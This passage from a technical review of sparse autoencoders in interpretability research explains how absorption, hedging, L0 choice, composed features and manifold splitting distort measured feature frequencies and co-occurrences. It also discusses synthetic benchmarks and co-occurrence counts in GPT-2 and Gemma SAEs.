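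This rate differs from the table's m because its denominator includes all the parent's tokens. In the 0.3 and 0.1 example, complete absorption of the child gives a rate of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The same rate could come from many children, each missing a quarter of its cases. The correlations would be reversed in the first case but only weaker in the second. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report full absorption rates of 49.6% for a standard SAE on GPT-2 small and 23.3% for one on the larger model Mistral-7B. When they trained five standard designs on the same GPT-2 data, mean absorption ranged from 0.11 for TopK to 0.55 for JumpReLU, so no single correction factor could cover all five.

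The correct result for independent features comes from only four features in 50 dimensions, so it shows that independence causes no absorption, but not that SAEs generally measure independent features well. In a larger test with independent features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Plascencia, whose SAEs also failed without any hierarchy, suggests that denser firing and a stricter definition of success may explain part of the difference from earlier small experiments.

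### Hedging

Absorption happens when parent and child each have a latent. An SAE with too few latents makes another error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, isolated by training SAEs with a single latent on two features. The feature f1 fired on 25% of samples. Ideally the latent would track f1 and ignore f2. What it learned depended on how the two features occurred together:

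| Relation | f2's frequency when f1 fires | f2's frequency otherwise | True φ | Direction of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | f1 |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 0.40 | f1 plus about a quarter as much f2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | f1 plus some f2, if the sparsity penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | f1 minus some f2 |

Even correlations near 0.1 contaminated the latent. When the features were independent, f2's average went into the decoder bias, the constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction.

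An SAE latent can mix two features that occur together because mixing them lowers the reconstruction error. In the parent-and-child example, the parent f1 occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the child f2 on 10%. Suppose the SAE has no bias and a single latent that uses the same unit-length direction to encode and decode. If the latent points along f1, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child on 10% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards f2 adds some error when the parent is alone but removes more when both are present, so the average falls to 0.070. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these frequencies and found its minimum at such a mixture, with or without a sparsity penalty.

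A stronger sparsity penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, a latent tilted toward f2 also fires when f2 is alone, and the penalty discourages those extra firings. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the hedging. In a hierarchy, the child feature never fires without its parent, so the tilt adds no firings to penalize. With negatively correlated features, the latent tilts away from f2, which also adds no firings.

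Because f2 has no latent, none of its co-occurrences appear in the statistics. The latent for f1 can also fire too often. In the positively correlated case, it would fire on 32.5% of samples instead of 25% if it responded to every occurrence of f2. In a larger SAE, several latents may pick up parts of the same missing feature and then seem related. For example, suppose two independent features and a third, missing one each fire on 5% of tokens. In the worst case, the latents for the first two also fire whenever the missing feature is present, and their φ is about 0.49 instead of 0.

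#### How much hedging real SAEs show

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the further training should remove that feature from the old latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement along random directions, and compared each SAE with a copy trained equally long without the new latents. Hedging fell as the width grew from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero, and it was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. L0 affected hedging much less than width did.

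A single latent added to one SAE came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that introduces such links. This fits the parent-child pattern. But the measure records changes in the latents' directions, not in when they fire, so it can't be converted into an error in φ. New latents might also change the directions of old ones for other reasons, such as taking over part of a multidimensional feature.

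### Why more width does not solve the problem

Widening an SAE gives more features their own latents, which reduces hedging. But when a child feature gains a latent, absorption can then affect its parent's latent. In the 0.3 and 0.1 example, a one-latent SAE has a latent that fires on 40% of tokens and none for the child. A two-latent SAE has latents that fire on 30% and 10% of tokens and never together. Neither width gives the correct result, which is 40% and 10%, with the parent firing on all of the child's tokens. Widening does help when features are merely correlated. With two latents, Chanin and colleagues recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated pair perfectly.

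Hedging mixes the child's direction into both the parent's encoder and its decoder, while absorption subtracts some of that direction from the encoder only. A mismatch between encoder and decoder may therefore indicate absorption, and can be measured without ground truth, although it may have other causes. *HiPACE* reports a median cosine of 0.94 between encoder and decoder for the latents it studied in Pythia-160M, and concludes from this that hedging doesn't explain its results. But by the hedging paper's definition, hedging would produce close alignment.

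The nested losses of Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but the first latents form a very narrow SAE, so they hedge. Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel them by multiplying the inner SAE's loss by a weight β. In an experiment with one parent and three children, each firing on 15% of the parent's samples, β = 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, no single β worked for all three. The best value, about 0.17, left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging of the most common one. Choosing β correctly therefore requires knowing the conditional frequencies that the SAE was meant to measure.

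### An L0 that is too low or too high

An SAE can have enough latents but be unable to use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from five features that each fired on 40% of samples, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative part of it instead.

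When an SAE's L0 is too low, it hedges by mixing features, as it does when it has too few latents, because mixing lowers reconstruction error. In an experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary held to the same L0. The mixing affected every latent in the trained SAE and was worst for the most frequent features. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents remained correct.

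L0's effect on measured frequency is easy to predict, because the latents' frequencies add up to the L0. With 50 latents for 50 features, the average measured frequency is 45% of the true average at an L0 of 5 and 164% at an L0 of 18. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope fit this pattern. They had few false alarms and many misses at low L0, and the reverse was true at high L0.

The effect on correlation is harder to predict because the experiments report decoder directions, not joint firings. Suppose the encoder mixes features in the same way as the decoder, as in hedging. A latent that contains part of a positively correlated feature then gets a higher score when that feature is present, and a latent that contains a negative part of a negatively correlated feature gets a lower score. Both changes would exaggerate the true correlation. The limit on active latents works against this for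 positive correlations because it removes joint firings. A plain TopK SAE can also fix the average correlation between latents. If exactly K of N latents fire on every token and all are equally frequent, the average φ must be −1/(N − 1), whatever the text contains. This is −0.25 for five latents and practically zero for 16,384.

A tight limit on active latents can also make an SAE merge siblings into one family latent. This effect is behind the threshold in *HiPACE*, which tested TopK SAEs trained on artificial families. In 12 of 16 settings, the switch between one latent per child and one for the whole family came within one active latent of the predicted threshold. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguished the children.

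The correct L0 is unknown for real models, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for it. Most features are absent from any given activation, so most clean latents should have directions that barely overlap with it. Latents that mix features overlap with far more activations. In the 50-feature experiment, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents best detected labelled concepts at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If 200 is right, an SAE of the same width with an L0 of 50 understates the average firing frequency by a factor of four.

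This is one of the few estimates of a true co-occurrence statistic that doesn't just copy the SAE's own setting. It depends on absent features having little overlap with present ones. The experiment guaranteed this by placing all features at right angles, but related features in a language model may overlap. Some latents in Gemma-2-2B also seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, so a single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others.

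### Composed features

Sparsity can also favour one latent for a combination of features over a separate latent for each feature, even when neither feature implies the other. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of two features. Every sample contained one feature from each set, as an object might be red or green and also a circle or a square, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed the samples into two dimensions, and the SAE was trained on the compressed samples.

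The SAEs mostly learned the four combinations of features. In the example of colours and shapes, each true feature fires on half the samples. A colour and a shape have a φ of 0, and the two colours have a φ of −1. Latents for the combinations each fire on a quarter of the samples and never together, so every pair has a φ of −0.33. L0, the number active per sample, falls from 2 for the true features to 1 for the latents. An analyst who saw only these latents would find four mutually exclusive categories and no sign that colour and shape are independent properties.

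If no feature ever appears alone, the combinations could arguably be the natural units, so Anders and colleagues let 75% of samples contain just one feature. The SAEs then found the true features more often but still not reliably, and changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty produced no robust improvement. Penalising overlap between latents didn't help either, because the four combinations are the true directions turned by 45 degrees and so overlap no more than the true ones do. Knowing that a model's features were nearly orthogonal would have settled the two-dictionary example, but it doesn't distinguish the combinations from the true features here.

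The experiment is a special case because it has as many combinations as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 20 features but 100 combinations, each much rarer than its parts. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the features in such cases, unless two features almost always occur together. If they are right, composition is most likely for the pairs with the strongest true association, and a latent for the pair hides that association. φ also falls when the SAE keeps separate latents alongside the combined one, as in the earlier example of the "red triangle" latent.

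### One feature split into many latents

All the experiments so far assume that a feature is a single direction, but some properties appear to need more than one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week lie around a circle and those for colours lie on a curved surface. The circle lies in a plane, and the position on it corresponds to the day. An SAE can rebuild the circle only from single directions.

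Two perpendicular directions and their opposites could reconstruct any point on the circle, but a point halfway between two perpendicular latents incurs an L1 penalty √2 times as large as it would with a latent of its own. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for an ideal encoder, the perpendicular directions therefore do not minimise the L1 loss. They argue that adding latents keeps lowering the loss until the latents cover the whole feature, at a number proportional to t/λ for a circle and (t/λ)² for a sphere, where t is the feature's strength and λ the penalty. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents on an artificial circle, sphere and helix. Five standard designs, including ones without an L1 penalty, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of nearly parallel latents. The benefit may be small, however, since *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025)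 found that covering a circle with more and sparser latents reduced the loss only slightly.

When an SAE splits one feature into several latents, it creates correlations between those latents. Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of tokens, with all positions equally likely. If ten latents each cover a separate tenth of the circle, each fires on 1% of tokens and every pair has a φ of −0.01. If four latents instead point along two perpendicular axes and their opposites, each covers half the circle and fires on 5% of tokens. Neighbouring latents then have a φ of 0.47, and opposite ones a φ of −0.05. The feature and the text are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the SAE divides the circle.

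Bhalla and colleagues found that the sparsity setting, K, helps determine how SAEs divide a shape among latents. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of 48 artificial shapes. At very low K, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of latents. Near K = 4, small groups of latents captured whole shapes by firing together, and at higher K, many redundant latents fired for each point. In Llama-3.1-8B, all five SAE designs they tested gave a similarly redundant mixture, with some latents for a shape firing together and others excluding each other. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year. A decade latent and a last-digit latent can therefore fire together on a single year without two independent features being present.

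To work out from the counts which latents belong to one feature, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, a formula from physics that describes the joint pattern of firings with a base rate for each latent and a coupling for each pair. The couplings leave out correlations that pass through other latents. Grouping by coupling worked better than grouping by decoder direction for the colour, day and temperature latents, and about as well as grouping by conditional frequency. But the test used three latents from each of three shapes, and the method can't fully separate splitting from true co-occurrence, because two distinct features that directly depend on each other in the text would also have a strong coupling.

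Dalili and Mahdavi instead build the SAE from small blocks of directions, so that one block can represent a whole circle. On GPT-2 this also reduced the full absorption rate from 49.6% to 4.7%. Counting active blocks would avoid correlations between fragments of the same feature, as long as each block holds one feature and not several that often occur together.

### The direction of each bias

We know the direction of the error that absorption causes, even when we don't know its size. With hedging or a low L0, we may not know the direction either, because the sign of the mixture follows the sign of the true correlation. We would then need to know whether the true φ is positive or negative before correcting a latent's φ up or down. The entries below describe the usual tendency in the small experiments and the calculations based on them.

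| Distortion | Cause | Frequency | Correlation | Apparent hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Sparsity pressure when one feature implies or strongly predicts another | Too low for the parent | Too low, and can change from positive to negative | Weakened or hidden |
| Hedging | Too few latents, with correlated features | Missing for features without a latent; can be too high for latents that mix them in | Direction depends on the true correlation; too high between latents that share a missing feature | Hidden if the child has no latent |
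| L0 too low | Too few active latents | Too low on average | Direction depends on the true correlation and on which joint firings the limit removes | Weakened when parent and child compete to fire |
| L0 too high | Too many active latents | Too high on average | No consistent direction | Can be overstated, because frequent latents cover more of the others' firings |
| Composed features | Sparsity pressure when a combination is common | Too low for the parts, or missing | Too low between the parts, or missing | Hidden between a combination and its parts |
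| Splitting of a many-dimensional feature | One direction per latent | Too low for each fragment compared with the whole | Negative between separate fragments, positive between overlapping ones | Can appear within a single feature |

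## Large synthetic tests and the assumptions they rest on

Small experiments show whether a distortion raises or lowers the co-occurrence counts. The size of the distortion in a language model depends on thousands of overlapping features with different frequencies and relations. Researchers try to reproduce these conditions in larger synthetic tests, but they have to choose the co-occurrence statistics themselves.

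### How SynthSAEBench generates data

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its generator builds each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a number gᵢ for every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature i becomes a candidate to fire if gᵢ exceeds the threshold τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the intended frequency and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For a frequency of 1%, the threshold is 2.33.
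2. It silences every child whose parent is silent. If several children of one parent are candidates, it keeps one of them at random.
3. It gives each firing feature a strength. A child's strength scales with its parent's.
4. It adds up the directions of the firing features, weighted by strength, plus a constant vector.

The first step introduces the correlations. Each gᵢ is a weighted sum of 25 random numbers shared by all features, plus its own noise. Feature i has a random weight Fᵢₖ on shared number k, so the correlation between gᵢ and gⱼ is the sum of FᵢₖFⱼₖ over the 25 numbers. With this "low-rank" scheme, the generator doesn't need to store 134 million separate correlations.

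| Setting | Standard value |
|---|---|
| Target frequencies | Zipf-like (proportional to rank to the power −0.5), scaled to run from 40% to 0.05% |
| Average number of active features (L0) | 34 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees with four exclusive children per parent and three levels below the root, 10,880 features in all |
| Correlation | 25 shared numbers, weights of typical size 0.1 |
| Average firing strength | From 5.0 down to 4.0 |
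| Recommended SAE | 4,096 latents, 200 million training samples |

With these settings, where weights are typically about 0.1, the correlation between two g's is usually around 0.05 in either direction. If two features each fire on 1% of samples, a correlation of +0.05 makes them fire together about 40% more often than chance, but their φ is only about 0.004. The small experiments on hedging used values of φ above 0.1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the roots and the features outside the trees as firing independently, which is nearly true.

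All the strong dependence is within the trees. The generator assigns features to the trees in order of frequency, so the 128 most frequent features are all roots and the 5,504 features outside the trees are the rarest. An SAE with 4,096 latents has room for roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, all of which belong to trees. Nobody has shown that frequency and hierarchy are linked this way in a language model.

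Mutually exclusive siblings also limit how often each other can fire. The target frequencies of the 128th root's four children add up to more than one and a half times the root's own frequency, but exclusive children cannot together fire more often than their root. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for such losses but call the correction approximate, so one has to count the firings to know the true frequencies, even in synthetic data.

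### Scores and what the settings change

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0s from 15 to 45. They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent's firings predicted the feature's. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, averaged an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true firings averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain information about the firings that the SAEs did not extract. Nonlinear features cannot explain the gap, because every feature is a single direction by construction. A shortage of latents may explain some of it, since the SAEs had only one latent for every four features, which made hedging likely.

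*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 raised the previous best of 0.88 to 0.97 in about two days with light guidance. One change was an encoder that refines its first estimate over several steps. A commenter reported 0.989 with a different method, which drops any latent that the reconstruction does not need. These gains may not carry over to language models. The post reports mixed results there so far, and its author suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to this one synthetic world.

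The same author trained a 4,096-latent decoder on the true firings, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.87 with the true directions. An SAE's directions can thus be noticeably wrong even when its firings, which determine the co-occurrence counts, are nearly right.

But none of the benchmark's standard metrics compares pairs of latents. In the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short", an F1 of 0.95 occurred alongside a joint count of zero, so we can't infer the error in co-occurrence from a score of 0.88 or 0.97. One could measure that error on this benchmark by comparing φ for each pair of features with φ for the matching pair of latents.

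When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the typical correlation weight from 0 to 0.25, most designs reconstructed better and F1 fell slightly. But the correlations varied less than the settings did, because the shared part of gᵢ cannot have a variance above 1. The generator shrinks all the weights whenever any feature would come too close to that limit. With 16,384 features and 25 shared numbers, this should start at a setting of about 0.125, beyond which the typical correlation stays near 0.08. The small fall in F1 is therefore the effect of weak correlations only, and strong ones might do more harm.

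The designs ranked much the same with a deeper hierarchy that had two children per parent and six levels below the root. Making the firing strengths more variable improved the latents' directions but lowered F1 for every design, because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set the correlations, the hierarchy, the number of features or the amount of superposition, but they could tie a few other quantities to real models. The length of the activations matches layer 10 of Pythia-160M. The average overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour, a cosine of about 0.15, is roughly what a billion random directions would have in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But overlap is a poor guide to the number of features because it grows so slowly as features are added. In 2,304 dimensions, going from ten million random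 directions to a billion raises it only from about 0.11 to 0.13.

### Independent features in a crowded space

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes the opposite assumption, that features fire independently, so the true φ is zero for every pair. It places 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gives the SAEs the correct number of latents and L0 (20). When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered three features. When the frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other three designs only 7–9%.

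SAEs can therefore fail badly without any correlation or hierarchy, so a poor result on a real model is not by itself evidence of either. The frequency distribution alone more than halved TopK's score. Crowding probably matters too. As a rule of thumb, sparse codes need about k ln(M/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. That gives about 101 dimensions for this test, which has 100, and about 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. TopK's 99.9% shows that recovery was still possible despite the crowding.

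The SAEs mostly found the most common features, so the missing ones account for a smaller share of firings than of features. If the recovered 8% are the most common features, they account for about 55% of all firings and 30% of all joint firings. For the 43% that TopK recovered, the shares are about 99% and 97%. These calculations also assume that the SAEs detect each recovered feature's firings correctly, which the recovery score does not measure.

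The choice of frequencies also reintroduces circularity. *Sanity Checks* justifies its long tail of rare features by citing Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs, so its evidence is the frequencies of SAE latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* sorted the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and as rank to the power −0.57 in one with about 32,000. The exponent may therefore depend on the SAE as well as on the language model, and a simulation that copies it may reproduce the distortion it was built to measure.

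### Matching simulated worlds to a real model

An experimenter could avoid relying on a single set of assumptions by simulating many synthetic datasets, each with its own number of features, frequencies, correlations and hierarchy. They would train the same kind of SAE on each and keep the datasets whose SAE output resembles the output from a real model. Statisticians call this approximate Bayesian computation and use it for processes that they can simulate but cannot invert. It suits the equation q = E(p) p from the account of the circle because training an SAE on a dataset with statistics p produces the errors E(p), so nobody has to know them beforehand. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose similar future work that would compare how SAEs train on synthetic data and on language models.

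In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge describe an early, informal comparison from 2023 between artificial data and data from a language model. At first the two gave different results, for instance in the number of latents that never fired. They then raised the number of features from two to eight times the number of dimensions, replaced an exponential fall in feature frequency with a power law, and switched to a much smaller language model. The results became much more alike, but because they made all three changes at once, we can't tell which was responsible. They still listed the correlation structure of the features as an open question.

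Requiring a synthetic world to match real SAE output narrows the candidates. For example, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every real SAE they tested, so a world in which SAEs never absorb anything is a poor candidate. But some worlds can't be distinguished this way. The two dictionaries for one hierarchy produce identical activations, so no comparison of SAE output can separate them.

Worlds with different activations can also agree on a particular result. The loss of an SAE falls roughly as a power of its width N, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling* derives such a law from two different worlds:

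- Every feature is a single direction, and the i-th most common one has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The SAE gives one latent to each feature, starting with the most common, and the loss falls as N^−α.
- Features have many dimensions, and n latents on one feature reduce its loss to n^−β, with β below α. The SAE keeps subdividing common features, and the loss falls as N^−β.

A measured exponent of 0.5 could come from α = 0.5 if features are single directions, or from β = 0.5 and α = 1 if features are many-dimensional. A hundredfold increase in width would uncover 100 times as many features in the first case and about 32 times as many in the second. Firing frequencies would also mean different things, since many latents in the second case are fragments of one feature.

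Heavy subdivision should produce many latents with nearly parallel directions, but the same paper found few of these in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The few examined in one SAE each had a nearest neighbour that never fired. This is evidence against extreme subdivision in those SAEs, but not against milder forms.

Noise in the metrics limits how closely a simulation can be expected to match. Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average for the steadiest probing test and 23% for a test that removes 50 latents to disrupt one classifier while sparing others. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, only seven of 34 metrics distinguished them more clearly than chance would. Because noisy metrics allow only approximate matching, they rule out fewer simulated worlds. Some metrics also require real text or a working language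 model, so they cannot be computed in a simulated world.

#### Why familiar failures are weak evidence

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs fail on SynthSAEBench much as they do on language models. Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction, all designs do worse than probes, and a higher L0 produces fewer misses but more false alarms. However, the ranking of designs barely changed when they varied the correlations, hierarchy depth and frequencies. This stability is useful for comparing designs, but it means we cannot use the ranking to infer which correlations are realistic, because that ranking is about equally likely under all the settings they tried.

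A simulated world could match real language models on familiar SAE scores without resembling anything that a language model learns. In *Sanity Checks*, SAEs trained on synthetic data with independent features reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. The paper also used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with ones whose weights were partly frozen at random values or held close to them. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often have reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those from trained models.

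A more informative comparison would use results that depend strongly on the assumptions in question. One candidate is the distribution of φ between latents, especially if the comparison includes how it changes with width and L0.

### Activations assembled from GPT-2's latents

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, compared artificial and real activations by their effect on the language model. They took a real activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small, moved it towards a target in 100 steps, and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. The targets were other real activations, random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, or sums of SAE latents with strengths copied from a real activation. The table gives the average step and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the results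 for real targets, where 0 means identical distributions. "Relative steps" are hundredths of the distance to the target.

| Target | Average step, fixed length | Distance from real, fixed length | Distance from real, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents with matching frequencies | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
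| Latents with matching frequencies and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the synthetic targets behaved much more like real activations when their latents also had realistic angles to the strongest latent. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents". However, part of the improvement arose because the angle-matched targets lay closer to the starting point. With relative steps, the angle-matched targets reproduced the real results only slightly better than the frequency-matched ones, and targets built from randomly chosen latents did better than both.

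Giglemiani and colleagues' other test gives stronger evidence that sums of latents lack something real activations have. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect on the final layer. The plateaus around sums of latents were less pronounced, and even with matched angles they looked like those around random points. The sums left out co-occurrence, which may explain the difference. But they also did not closely reproduce the real distribution of angles, and the researchers tested only one layer on ten-token prompts.

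One could repeat the test with latents that fire together as often as they do in real text or, at the extreme, copy whole sets of latent values from real tokens. Copying them would reproduce the SAE's reconstructions, which should behave much like real activations if the SAE reconstructs well, even if its dictionary is wrong. The test can therefore show that a simulation lacks some dependence between latents, but passing it would not show that the latents are the model's features.

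### Correlations taken from text

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) takes its correlations from text, without using an SAE. Its Bag-of-Words Superposition setup uses the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A small autoencoder is trained to compress the list into a few hundred numbers and then reconstruct it. This autoencoder stands in for the language model because it has to store known features in superposition.

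If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and wᵢ is the word's direction, the restored value is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The sum is the interference from other words. In the usual account of superposition, which assumes independent features, interference is noise for the network to suppress. With correlated words it can help. "December" in a passage makes "Christmas" more likely, so the network benefits from giving the two overlapping directions. In 81% of the held-out samples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word.

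The directions therefore came to reflect co-occurrence. Words on related topics formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, because January shares more passages with February and December than with August. The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours overlap because storing V words separately needs a total squared weight of about V, whereas projecting them onto m shared dimensions needs only m.

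SynthSAEBench draws its feature directions at random and chooses separately which features occur together. If language models behave like Prieto and colleagues' network, their feature directions are linked to which features co-occur, and SAEs may make different errors on real activations than on the benchmark. Such a link would also be a reason not to reject a dictionary merely because its directions overlap.

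Inferring co-occurrence from the angles would be unreliable, though. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months became orthogonal even though their co-occurrence in the text had not changed. Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. Structure can also appear without any co-occurrence. A network trained to give the relative positions of pairs of American cities arranged the cities like a map, although each pair appeared only once in the data.

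Word statistics have the advantage of not depending on any SAE, but they describe concepts in the text, which may differ from the model's features. One feature might cover several words, and others might track grammar or a prediction about the next word. Word statistics also use a different window from feature measurements. "January" and "December" often appear in the same passage but are never the same token. A language model's activation for a token also reflects the preceding text, so feature co-occurrence may lie between the passage level and the token level.

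The samples record only whether a word is present, so they contain none of the weak firings that make absorption partial. They also lack a general property, such as "starts with S", that must be present whenever "short" is. Training SAEs on the compressed samples would still show how far the latents' correlations depart from the known correlations, which came from real text. Prieto and colleagues suggest the setup as a benchmark for SAEs but leave that experiment to future work.

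## Co-occurrence and hierarchy counted in real language-model SAEs

Researchers have counted how often SAE latents fire together in several language models. To test whether such a count describes the model or the SAE, they can train SAEs of different widths, L0s or designs on the same activations. Because the activations are the same, any change in the count comes from the SAE. A count that stays the same is more credible, although all the SAEs could share an error.

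### The counts of 2024

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of SAE latents fired on the same token. They used SAEs on two layers of GPT-2 Small, including seven on layer 8 that ranged from 768 to 49,152 latents, and Gemma Scope SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2-2b. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as firing only if its activation exceeded 1.5. They compared each pair's joint frequency with P(i)P(j), the value expected if the two latents were independent. Many pairs fired together less often than that, and some more often.

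To find groups, Clarke and colleagues scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity and removed weak links until no group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up alone, and the rest formed small clusters, such as one for the months of the year. The Jaccard similarity of two latents can't exceed the rarer one's frequency divided by the more common one's, so a rare child gets a low score with a common parent even if the parent fires whenever the child does. This is partly why they chose the measure, and it makes their clusters poorly suited to finding hierarchy.

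Li and colleagues looked for much larger groups. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, through Gemma-2-2b and recorded the latents of one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They computed φ for each pair over blocks of 256 tokens and grouped latents that tend to fire in the same blocks. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English group split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. The code group appeared under all five co-occurrence measures they tried.

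They then tested whether latents in the same group also point in similar directions. The groups matched a separate grouping by direction 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. A classifier could also predict a latent's group from its direction, scoring 74 standard deviations higher than in the same test with random directions.

These comparisons rule out chance but not the SAE as the cause. If an SAE splits one feature into several latents, the fragments have similar directions and appear in the same documents. Hedging can have a similar effect, because it mixes features that occur together. A better null comparison would be an SAE trained on artificial activations whose features co-occur realistically but have random directions. The generator behind SynthSAEBench could produce such activations. The division between code and English is better supported, because Li and colleagues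 also checked the groups against the collection's own document types.

### Joint firing without joint presence

Even an accurate count of joint firings can mislead if we interpret it using the latents' labels. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found one latent that fires on the "of" in "some of" and another on the "of" in "all of". Both fire in "most of", and their relative strength shifts gradually between "many of" and "almost all of". Their joint count therefore measures how often a text mentions an intermediate quantity rather than how often the two phrases occur together.

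In one GPT-2 Small cluster, a latent looks like a second "Tuesday" latent when examined alone, but it also fires on other days of the week when no space precedes the word. On "Friday" without a preceding space, it is about as active as the "Friday" latent. An analyst who trusted the labels would conclude that Tuesday and Friday can occur on the same token.

Ambiguous words also produce joint firings. Latents for different uses of "how" fire together when the text could be either a question or a statement. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar overlap between verb and noun latents on words that can be either, and also reports that adjective latents often fire with nouns. If the language model represents both readings of an ambiguous word, the co-occurrence count may be correct for the model's features even though only one of the concepts is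 present in the text.

Missing joint firings are just as hard to interpret. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for the number words from "two" to "ten", but not "one". They trained a probe for all ten words. The latent closest to the probe's direction fires most strongly on "one", but it rarely fired with the other number latents. They suspected absorption but could not tell whether the SAE or the model was responsible. The months cluster in GPT-2 similarly lacked "May", but that could be because "may" is also a common verb.

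### Two explanations for the effect of width

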